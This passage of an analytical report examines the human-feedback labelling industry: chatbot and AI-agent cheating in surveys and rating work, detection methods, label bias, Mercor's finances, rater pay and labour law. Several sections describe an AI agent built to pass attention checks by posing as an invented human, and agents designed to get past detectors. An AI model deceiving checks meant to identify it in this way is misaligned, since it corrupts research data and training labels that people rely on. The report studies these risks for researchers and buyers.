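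This concentration helps buyers. Suppose that 3% of a project's judgments come from a chatbot. If each of 100 raters uses it for 3% of their work, no rater stands out. If three raters use it for all of their work, the vendor has plenty of evidence about each of them and can solve the problem by removing them.

The two studies of agents are harder to reconcile. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 2.4% of people tested in person failed the AI tests, so even the best platform's 6% is well above the error rate. But the failure rate could be higher online even without agents, because people at home may be more distracted than people in a room with a researcher, and some may have asked a chatbot for help. The automated responses that the ten-platform study found on Mechanical Turk looked more like old-fashioned scripts than AI.

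### The dispute over AI agents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) started the debate over AI-written survey answers. Westwood, a political scientist, built an agent that answers as an invented person with an age, an income and a home state, and that remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. There is also a financial incentive to use AI. An AI response costs about five cents, while a survey might pay a person $1.50, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

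These results concern what an agent can do. Westwood believes that AI fraud is already happening but accepts that nobody has precisely measured how much.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's paper doesn't distinguish between people who use a chatbot for help, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a panel with no human involvement. An agent operating on a panel by itself would need a believable account history and would have to get past checks that compare accounts. Westwood didn't test whether an agent could do this. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code, and that a later paper by Westwood and Samuel Frederick reported rates of suspected AI help but gave no sign of having applied routine quality controls first.

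They are not neutral, since one of the five, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026, and they posted it themselves.

Gordon also led the ten-platform study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded it and supplied the detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and flagged none of 124 people. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't released it. He has also withheld something the other side would need to test his claims.

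The trial's more serious limit is that it used five known agents. If someone designed an agent to get past the tool, as Westwood did with attention checks, the tool would count it as human. The figure of 1% or less therefore covers only agents that Prolific's tool can recognise.

Evidence that bots are already taking part in online studies has also proved weak. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might be in one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they concede that another researcher, Chetverikov, has convincingly shown their evidence to be insufficient, though they still think the danger is real.

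Ordinary commercial agents were surprisingly little help in faking survey responses in early 2026. In February, Xu and Malkin asked three of them to fill in the drone survey 270 times, and they finished it 63 times. Gemini refused every time, and Claude refused all 30 requests in which the survey asked for human answers only. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent disclosed that AI had been involved. A rater who can't build software would have had trouble automating the job with these tools, although agents have improved since then.

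AI agents can do what Westwood says they can, but as Rothschild and colleagues point out, nobody has shown large numbers of them on well-run panels. That could change fast. Gordon told Retraction Watch that it is now hard to predict even a couple of months ahead.

For now, careless people are probably a bigger problem than agents. One researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* expects 5–10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. In the ten-platform study, the differences in human quality between types of platform were several times as large as the effect of agents or chatbot help. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) uses the same study to argue that a good respondent costs $8.26 on panels that recruit directly and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other panels.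 Bradley is chief executive of Prolific, which runs a direct panel and so has a commercial interest in this comparison.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

There are no comparable statistics for paid AI training, but workers have been dismissed for using AI. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called using AI the quickest way to get kicked off and said there were "tons" of cases among thousands of workers. Another shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work, and told Cox they had needed a boost.

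Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company says its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

We can't reliably estimate from these accounts what share of contractors fake their feedback or have AI write it. A hundred dismissals would seem like a lot to anyone following the project's chat channels, but they would be only 1% of ten thousand contractors. The count would also leave out anyone who hadn't been caught.

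According to internal documents that Cox obtained, reviewers checking for AI use must not run detectors such as GPTZero, which the documents call unreliable. They should judge the overall pattern of a person's work, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. They also must not tell a rater what raised suspicion, in case that helps the rater hide AI use.

The ban on detectors is sensible. Xu and Malkin cite several studies in which detectors did badly, and short answers are especially hard to classify. But human judgment isn't reliable enough to replace detectors. When two researchers read the drone answers, they cleared 11 people whom the behavioural signals had flagged and suspected six who hadn't been flagged.

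Fast work is also a doubtful sign of AI use. In that experiment, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. A reviewer who treats speed as evidence may accuse experienced raters. Researchers use the same signs. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers had noticed AI-written ones. Of those 44, 64% had relied on writing style and 64% on speed to spot them, and 39% had rejected people's submissions. A wrongly accused rater on an OpenAI project is even worse off, because nobody will tell them what the evidence is.

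### Sabotage

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they either chose answers at random or chose the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor wondered how much difference this made when hundreds of other people were rating too.

In the Bradley-Terry example from the start of this report, answer A's share of the choices fell from 73% to about 68% when a fifth of the raters flipped coins. A tenth of the raters could cause the same drop by always reporting the opposite of their real choice, so one saboteur does as much harm as two random clickers. A single saboteur among 300 raters lowers the share only from 73% to 72.8%.

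The contractor's doubts were therefore reasonable for a large project where many people judge similar answers. Sabotage matters much more when a handful of experts do all the work, or when each item gets only one label. If one person marks a dangerous answer "safe" and nobody else checks it, the false label goes into the training data.

### Why AI-written labels do more harm than random ones

Random clicks make raters' preferences harder to detect, whereas using a chatbot's judgments shifts the results toward the chatbot's choices. Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 55% of the time, and a popular chatbot would pick the long one 80% of the time. The table gives the share of choices that favour the short answer when a fifth of the raters either click at random or use the chatbot's choices.

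| What a fifth of the raters do | Choices for the short answer | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, like everyone else | 55% | The short answer is better |
| Click at random | 54% | The short answer is slightly better |
| Ask the chatbot | 48% | The long answer is better |

More data helps with random clicks, because the errors cancel out and the short answer still gets more votes, but it doesn't help with the chatbot's labels, which are all biased in the same direction.

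Majority voting fails for the same reason. If each of three raters has a 20% chance of using the same chatbot, at least two of them will have used it on about one item in ten. If it gives them the same answer, that answer becomes the majority result. Matching chatbot answers also raise the vendor's agreement rate, even though fewer people are judging the items themselves.

A lab that knowingly uses AI feedback can choose the model, test it for bias and pay a fraction of the price of human feedback. When AI labels are passed off as human, the lab pays for human judgment but gets labels from a model it can't identify, possibly an old version of its own. Biases that people were supposed to correct, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests, can then pass from one model to the next with apparent human approval.

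Quality bonuses may even reward cheating. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, suspected cheats outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A gap that large would put a typical cheat ahead of about 93% of honest participants.

AI suggestions can influence feedback even when raters are honest. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave 410 crowd workers subjective labelling tasks, some with an AI's suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but they made them feel more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's. A model tested against these AI-assisted labels scored much higher than it did against labels from people working alone. A lab that tests its safety filters this way could conclude that they match human judgment when they mostly match another model's suggestions.

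### Checking who people are and how they work

Identity checks are good at stopping invented people and duplicate accounts, but they do little about rented accounts and nothing about a verified rater who asks a chatbot for answers. They also require raters to hand over sensitive information. According to a summary by DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, Outlier's policy allows the company to collect government ID and selfies and to share data with business partners, AI companies and law enforcement. A leak would be serious for people who may have worked on a project for only a few days.

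Checks on behaviour, such as pasting, typing and mouse movements, address the problem more directly, but they require monitoring people as they work. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* also warns that methods based on internet addresses need careful review under EU data protection rules. CloudResearch, a rival of Prolific, advertises 100% accuracy against AI agents "under current conditions" and has backed a $50,000 MIT-run contest to build an agent that escapes detection. An open contest is a better test than a vendor's own trial because entrants have an incentive to beat the detector.

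Even an accurate check can flag more honest people than cheats when cheats are rare. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a video test that 98% of Prolific respondents passed and only 17% of AI agents did. Suppose a vendor gives this test to 10,000 raters, 100 of whom are AI agents. It would catch 83 of the agents, but 198 honest people would also fail, so about 70% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. This is fine if failing leads to a second check, but an automatic ban would remove more than two honest raters for every agent.

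Blocking a shortcut can also make the work worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of using AI. People who had no intention of doing the work found another way to avoid it, and 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Bradley promises that Prolific will refund buyers twice the cost of a response if an AI agent turns up in a study. Guarantees like this are a standard remedy in markets where buyers can't see quality, because sellers of bad products have to pay more refunds. But this one covers only agents that somebody detects, and it doesn't cover the more common problem of people getting help from a chatbot.

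### A test that needs no answer key

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works on clicks. It builds on Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer prediction score, which is raters' agreement on the same item minus their agreement on different items. Raters who all copy a chatbot can score very well on this measure, so the new method has the buyer also ask a chatbot to judge the items, and compares raters only within groups of items where the chatbot gave the same answer.

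Suppose people would prefer answer A in 70% of the pairs for which the buyer's chatbot chose A. Suppose also that careful raters pick the better answer 85% of the time, and that raters who cheat get exactly the same answers from a chatbot as the buyer did.

| The two raters | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 74.5% | 53.9% | 20.6 |
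| One careful, one copying a chatbot | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Both copying a chatbot | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In this group, two copyists always answer "A" whatever the item, so their perfect agreement earns nothing. Careful raters score well because they tend to notice the chatbot's mistakes on the same items.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers rated by people on Prolific. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method gave an honest rater a higher score than a cheat in 85% of random pairings. Older methods did so in 65–70%, and in their worst tenth of trials they ranked the cheat above the honest rater more often than not.

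The remaining 15% error rate is too high to justify firing people. Some honest raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult items or because the original data contained real cheats. The method is better suited to comparing whole batches or choosing whose work to review.

The test also works less well if cheats use a different model from the buyer's. Two other models can share opinions that the buyer's model lacks, so raters who copy those opinions earn some credit. A buyer could repeat the test with several popular chatbots, but this would cost more, and raters can choose from many more models than the five that Zhang and colleagues tried.

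The score measures what people notice that the chatbot misses, so honest raters' scores fall as chatbots get better at predicting human choices. If a chatbot predicted those choices perfectly, honest raters would score zero, the same as raters who copied the chatbot, and the buyer couldn't tell them apart. However, the buyer would also have little reason to pay people to rate those items.

Preventing cheating may be cheaper than detecting it. Asking people not to use AI costs nothing, and Xu and Malkin recommend it, though the fall from 8% to zero in their experiment could have been chance. Higher pay might also help by giving raters more to lose, or it might just attract more cheats. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered an experiment on the economic causes of AI use, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, with about 3,000 Prolific participants. It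 runs until 31 December 2026.

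## Can an independent company make a lasting business of selling feedback?

Some vendors have become very rich by selling feedback, but a large vendor has few ways to keep rivals out. Labs can switch vendors between projects, and raters can work for several vendors at once. The cheapest ways for a vendor to protect its profits, such as paying raters only when there is work, tend to make the feedback worse.

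### Mercor's accounts

The expert network Mercor is the best case to study because reporters have seen its finances. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue (everything clients pay, including the raters' share) at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

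Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share left after these payments and other direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Zhidongxi. A third of the half-year's revenue is roughly $200 million, which has to cover staff, offices and software.

Mercor said in July that it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, as Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. That figure is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, so June brought in about $167 million, compared with an average of $89 million a month over the previous five months. "Recurring" usually describes subscriptions, but Mercor's clients buy projects and can stop buying them.

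Still, June doesn't look like a fluke. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If contractor pay is two-thirds of revenue, clients were paying Mercor about $2.2 billion a year.

In November, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion. That is about 30 times its gross profit, since a 33% margin on revenue of $2 billion a year leaves $660 million. The investors are presumably counting on growth and on Mercor's forecasts that its margin will reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. To reach 46%, Mercor would have to cut its spending on raters and other direct costs from $67 to $54 of every $100 it bills. It could do that by raising prices, automating some of the work, selling the same data more than once or paying raters less. The accounts don't show which of these raised the margin from 27% to 33%.

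### If one client in four leaves

Suppose a vendor bills four equal clients a total of $100 and has $33 left after direct costs. Assume that its fixed costs, the ones it has to pay however much work comes in, are $28. (The $28 is invented for the example and isn't an estimate of Mercor's costs.)

| What happens | Revenue | Raters and other direct costs | Fixed costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
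| All four clients stay | $100 | $67 | $28 | $5 |
| One client leaves | $75 | $50.25 | $28 | −$3.25 |
| All four get a 5% discount, and raters' pay stays the same | $95 | $67 | $28 | $0 |
| One client leaves, but the gross margin is 46% | $75 | $40.50 | $28 | $6.50 |

With a 33% margin, this vendor can lose only about 15% of its revenue before it makes a loss. Even if every client stays, a 5% discount wipes out the profit, and a client that supplies a quarter of the revenue is in a good position to ask for one. If the vendor passes the discount on to its raters, their pay falls by about 7.5%.

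Real costs are less rigid than this. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Some of that spending would presumably fall if a client left. Growth can also make up for a lost client. Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach in March, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), but Mercor's monthly revenue had roughly doubled by June.

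That doesn't reassure me much, because Mercor lost Meta as a customer while other labs were spending more. The labs use similar methods and many depend on outside investors, so a change in training technique or a shortage of money could make several of them cut their orders at once.

Mercor is looking for customers other than foundation-model companies. Zhidongxi reports that Mercor's fundraising documents list the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as clients. In the same documents, Mercor forecasts that AI start-ups and large corporations will bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028, and that the model companies' share of revenue will be below a third by 2030.

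This would make Mercor a safer business, but alignment might gain little. Foody describes building tests of how well AI agents handle a company's own workflows. A bank that orders such a test isn't buying judgments about whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. Alignment would benefit mainly indirectly, because the bank's payments could help Mercor keep its recruiters and its pool of lawyers and doctors while the labs weren't ordering.

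### Why size doesn't keep rivals out

A vendor has to attract both labs and raters. Labs want plenty of qualified raters, so that the vendor can fill an order quickly, and raters want plenty of orders. Economists call this a two-sided market. In some two-sided markets, such as online auctions, one company ends up with nearly everyone, because a new site is no use to sellers until it has buyers.

Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies and belongs to a venture capital firm, expects Mercor to benefit in this way. It argues that better vetting leads to better placements, which produce data on who performs well, and that this data improves the vetting again. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025.

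However, this kind of advantage is much weaker when people can easily use several companies at once, which economists call multi-homing. A rater with a Mercor account loses nothing by opening others at Surge AI, Outlier and micro1. Websites such as AITraining.jobs list openings from different vendors and let raters compare them. Labs also buy from more than one vendor. A new vendor can therefore offer raters extra work and labs an extra source of raters without having to persuade either to leave Mercor.

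Handshake, which spent its first decade as a job site for college graduates, did this very quickly. Another report by The Information puts its gross annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $5–10 million a year earlier. Handshake already had a large pool of graduates, so most start-ups couldn't copy it, but other big job sites could try. Mercor's head start in vetting is probably not decisive, since a newcomer grew roughly a hundredfold in a year.

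The records of past work are probably the most durable part of the advantage Contrary describes. A rater can join another vendor in an afternoon but can't bring proof of which tasks they did well, so the new vendor has to test them again. Even these records lose value as the work changes, because someone who was good at choosing between two chat replies in 2024 may be bad at writing a rubric for a merger agreement. Convincing a client that the vetting works is also hard, since InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other slightly less than its unscreened ones.

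### Orders that stop and start

Serving several labs helps a vendor handle irregular orders. Suppose each client needs 1,000 raters in half of all weeks and none in the others. A vendor with one client needs 500 raters on average, but if it keeps 500 available, it has 500 too many or too few every week. With four clients whose busy weeks are unrelated, it needs 2,000 on average and is typically off by 1,000, or 50%. With 16 such clients, it is typically off by 25%. For n clients, the typical error is 1/√n of the average.

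Only about half a dozen companies buy human feedback in bulk, and even with six clients, a seller's forecast of total demand would still have an error of about 41%. The error is larger if labs tend to want the same thing at the same time. The seller also can't use idle lawyers to fill an order for physicists.

Irregular orders are one of the main reasons that vendors exist, because a lab with steady work can hire raters itself. A vendor that pays raters two-thirds of its revenue charges the lab $75 for an hour of work and pays the rater $50. If a lab needs 40 raters full-time for a year, or about 80,000 hours, the markup comes to $2 million, which would pay for a good recruiting team. For a two-week project, the markup is only $80,000, and the lab would struggle to find and test 40 specialists and handle their payroll for that amount.

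A vendor is easiest to replace when a lab uses the same raters for many months. This is a problem for alignment, because a lab needs to keep the same raters that long to check whether their standards are drifting. Keeping the lab's identity secret gives the vendor some protection, since raters can't offer to work directly for a lab they can't identify.

### Selling the same data twice

Any number of labs can train on a finished rubric at almost no extra cost, whereas a lawyer's hour can go to only one client. Selling the same data more than once could therefore make vendors far more profitable. Suppose a vendor spends $67 on a dataset and sells it to one lab for $100, for a margin of 33%. If it then licenses the same dataset to a second lab for $50, with no new rating costs, its revenue rises to $150 and its margin to 55%.

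Labs usually have good reason to stop vendors from reselling their data, because data gives the buyer no lead if it improves a rival's model equally. Under a contract like Anysphere's, the client owns everything the vendor makes on the job. A vendor that wants to resell data therefore has to produce it at its own expense and hope somebody buys it.

Mercor also offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks on its *Off-the-shelf data* page and advertises them as the same datasets that top AI labs use. Two of the largest sets listed contain 12,000 and 10,000 programming and computer-terminal tasks. Others cover finance, law, medicine and web research. Buyers can inspect samples before they pay, and Mercor can extend many of the sets on request.

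Almost everything in the catalogue trains models to do more kinds of work. Oversight data is harder to resell. A preference comparison judges two answers from a particular model, so it becomes less useful once a lab's newer model stops giving answers like those, whereas a hard programming problem stays useful until models can solve it. Resale will therefore probably lower the price of capability data more than the price of judgments about harm.

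That's a pity, because labs arguably have less to lose from sharing safety data. If five labs each pay $1 million for similar judgments of dangerous medical advice, they could instead pay $200,000 each for one shared set, or keep spending $5 million between them and get a set five times as large. A vendor could organise such a purchase, but it would earn less from the cheaper version, and the labs would have to reveal to one another what they were worried about.

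### Why labs want a neutral seller

A lab's orders reveal its research plans. A request for thousands of rubrics about insurance claims suggests that the lab is building something for insurers, and a set of stumpers shows where its current model fails. Codenames hide this from raters but not from the vendor's managers. If one lab owned the vendor, competing labs would give that lab this information with every order.

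This is probably why customers reportedly stopped working with Scale AI after it sold a 49% stake to Meta in June 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of Mercor's growth that year came from those customers.

Independence is therefore worth a lot of money. Suppose five labs each spend $100 million a year with a vendor whose gross margin is 33%. The vendor makes a gross profit of $165 million a year. If one lab buys the vendor and the other four leave, that profit falls to $33 million, all of it from the new owner's own orders. A lab would buy the vendor only if it wanted something besides the business, such as the people who run it. Meta also hired Scale's founder and several other senior staff.

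So the market gives vendors a strong reason to stay independent, but it doesn't guarantee that they keep clients' secrets, because a vendor with no lab among its owners can still use what it learns from one client to serve another. Foody presents this as an advantage of working with both labs and ordinary companies: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." That is harmless if Mercor has learned how to run a legal project, but if it has learned which legal questions a lab's model gets wrong, the lab has reason to object and would have trouble proving that anyone had used the information.

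Selling to everyone creates problems too. Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian summary of a Forbes article, reports that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and said that Chinese clients brought in less than 1% of revenue. The critics founded companies that compete with Mercor, so they gain if American labs become nervous about it.

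Vendors are still tempted to sell to Chinese labs, though. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), also citing Forbes, says that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers. A vendor that depends on a few American labs would take a considerable risk by upsetting them, even for a large new market.

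### How much power buyers have over pay

Vendors have little power over labs, but they and other buyers of small online tasks can have a great deal over raters. An employer has monopsony power when it can pay less without losing many workers, usually because they have few alternatives. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) found such power on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even though workers there can switch between thousands of tasks with a click.

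The researchers estimated the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in the work people offer an employer when it changes pay by 1%. A harder task may both pay more and attract fewer people, so they used machine learning on data from a large number of tasks posted on the site to remove the differences in pay that the tasks' own features could explain. They then measured how workers responded to the remaining differences. They also reanalysed five experiments with randomly set pay. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, so an employer that cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the work.

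Textbook economics gives the pay that would maximise an employer's profit:

pay = value of the work × elasticity / (1 + elasticity)

Workers get 80% of the value of what they produce with an elasticity of 4, and 9% with an elasticity of 0.1. Employers may not use all of their power to hold down wages, whether from decency or because they don't know they have it, so they may pay more than these percentages.

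The same elasticity would make pay cuts very tempting for the vendor in the earlier example. Suppose, for simplicity, that all its direct costs are raters' pay. If a 10% pay cut loses it 1% of its work, revenue falls to $99, payments to raters fall to $59.70 and profit rises from $5 to $11.30.

Expert raters probably have more bargaining power than Mechanical Turk workers. Some Mechanical Turk tasks took less than a minute and paid as little as $0.01, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary of the research. A lawyer with a busy practice can turn down a bad offer more easily than someone who lives on such tasks. But many of the experts don't have other steady work. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who can't find jobs.

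Opening accounts with several vendors protects raters less than it seems to. If four vendors all sell to OpenAI and Anthropic, a rater can be left without work on all four when one of those labs stops ordering.

### From $2 to $400 an hour

Kotaro Hara and colleagues published the best-known figures on crowd workers' earnings in 2018. From records of 3.8 million Mechanical Turk tasks by 2,676 workers, they calculated median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of the workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Earnings were low partly because some of the workers' time was unpaid, including time spent looking for tasks and doing work that clients then rejected.

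That has ended, but ordinary rating jobs still pay poorly. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by a union of Google workers and a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists rates that recruiters advertised in October 2026, as reported by Bloomberg.

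| Who | Hourly pay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, published 2018 | About $2 | Median, counting unpaid time |
| US data workers in the union survey | $15 | Median for paid hours |
| Business consultants at micro1 | $40–120 | Advertised range |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertised |
| Attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised |

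The advertised rates are a poor guide to what contractors earn. If Mercor pays 30,000 contractors about $4 million a day, each contractor earns an average of $133 a day. That equals 20 minutes of work at $400 an hour, or a little over six hours at the $21 an hour that Mercor paid people to tag Instagram videos. Most contractors must be earning much less than the top rates or getting only a few hours of work.

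Waiting lowers the real hourly rate further. In the union survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week. Someone who worked those hours at $15 an hour and waited another eight unpaid would earn $11.76 an hour. The survey is too small to describe the whole industry, and a union that campaigns on pay is likely to hear more from unhappy workers. But unpaid waiting is to be expected when clients order irregularly and vendors don't pay people to be available.

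### How turnover gets into the data

Dzieza follows a rater, under the pseudonym Katya, through several Mercor projects. The first, which she liked, paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that the client's project was over. On the second, tasks appeared at short notice and everyone rushed to do them before they ran out. A later project was nearly identical to the first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model in the same amount of time.

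Almost all the workers who talked to Dzieza said that as a project continued, the demands grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell, and new recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up. Workers with a complaint are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so these accounts don't establish how many projects follow this pattern. But the pattern fits the economics of a vendor with a thin margin, demanding clients and plenty of applicants.

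Shorter time limits can harm the data. One retail expert's limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompts so that the chatbots couldn't answer them. The client was paying for her knowledge of where models fail but received the models' suggestions instead.

Chris, a television writer, responded by doing some of his work unpaid. He paused the timer while he read the instructions, and again when a task ran over its limit. His work was genuine, but the log understated how long it took. If a task takes five hours and the log shows three and a half, managers will conclude that the limit is reasonable. They may then remove an honest rater who reports five hours, and keep the ones who hide their time or use a chatbot. Vendors say they need monitoring software to prevent cheating,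 but in that situation it partly selects for raters who cheat.

Pay cuts can also drive away skilled raters. Raters with good alternatives are the most likely to leave, and some have those alternatives because they are good at their jobs. Employers on Mechanical Turk lose little labour when they cut pay, but that small loss could include their best workers. A vendor might notice the loss only later, if at all, since few clients can measure the quality of a preference comparison.

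New recruits also need time to learn the rules. If that takes ten hours, it uses a fifth of the time of a rater who leaves after 50 hours, but only 2.5% for one who stays for 400. A vendor that pays for the learning time saves money by keeping raters, while one that leaves them to learn in their own time has less reason to keep them. In the union survey, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated task time said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

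A lab could prevent some of this by paying its vendor a retainer to keep raters between contracts and by requiring honest records of task times. But it would then pay more per judgment than a rival that did neither, and the benefit might take months to show up in a model.

### What employment law could cost

Vendors save money by treating raters as independent contractors, who generally don't get overtime, sick pay or a guaranteed minimum wage. Contractors have sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California, arguing that the companies should have treated them as employees.

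California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A vendor that sells ratings would have trouble arguing that rating is outside its usual business, and using software that records every minute makes it harder to argue that raters are free from its control. The state exempts some professions from this test, including lawyers and doctors, so a vendor's best-paid experts may be the hardest to reclassify as employees.

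If a vendor with a thin margin had to employ its workers, payroll taxes alone could eliminate its profit. American employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes. On the $67 in the earlier example, that is $5.13, slightly more than the profit. Overtime and paid waiting time would add to the cost. The vendor could pass the taxes on to clients by raising prices about 5%, a small amount compared with what labs spend on computing. Raising prices would be easier if its competitors had to do the same.

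The European Union has tried to impose such rules on all platforms at once. Its Platform Work Directive will give some workers what Parekh and Bell, of the employment law firm Littler, call a rebuttable presumption of employment, which means the platform has to prove that a worker is self-employed. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the other main rights: workers can get information about the automated systems that manage them, ask a person to review significant decisions, and contest them. Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it. The directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery, so it probably applies to many vendors with European raters.

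All 27 member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four did so on time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Lithuania was the fourth, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About half of the other countries were still debating legislation.

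A Czech draft law on platform work could apply to American vendors, because it covers platforms with workers in the country wherever the company is incorporated (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). These platforms would have to register with the labour inspectorate. The government planned for the main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027.

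A global standard would take longer. In 2025 the member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, decided to negotiate a binding convention on platform work, with the final round scheduled for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and ratification usually takes years.

Stricter laws could improve the feedback by making it more expensive for vendors to keep raters waiting and replace them at will. A vendor that already treats raters well would also stop losing orders to rivals that save money by treating them badly. But vendors recruit all over the world, and their cheapest response to one country's strict law is to stop hiring there. If that happened in Europe, a lab that wanted European judgments would have to pay extra for them or use raters from elsewhere.

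## What has happened to the companies and platforms that sold it?

Several of the best-known early sellers of human feedback have closed, shrunk or moved into other work. Amazon shut down Mechanical Turk in September 2026. Appen, an Australian company, has about half the revenue it had in 2021 and now earns most of it through its Chinese division. Scale AI is moving into building AI systems for businesses and governments. Meanwhile, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake have grown very quickly. This may be because the newer companies sell better judgments, but there is little public evidence that they do, and most of it comes from leaks or from the sellers themselves.

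### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to help label data for its own store, then launched it in 2005. Clients posted small tasks, often worth a few cents each, and paid only for work they accepted. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, though this isn't a recent count. Clients included AI research groups such as the Allen Institute for AI, which used the platform to build datasets that help models learn common sense.

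Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. In late August it gave everyone else 35 days' notice of the closure. The only reason Amazon has given, in a banner on the site, is that the decision followed "an assessment".

Other people have suggested reasons for the shutdown. Krista Pawloski, who has worked on the platform since 2008 and organises with the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that it had been in decline for years because Amazon put less into improving it while rivals arrived. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that AI can now do many of the simple tasks, and that workers were using AI to do them. These explanations are plausible, but Amazon hasn't confirmed any of them. If cheating was behind the decision, Amazon acted three years after the best-known estimate of chatbot use on the platform, which dates from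 2023.

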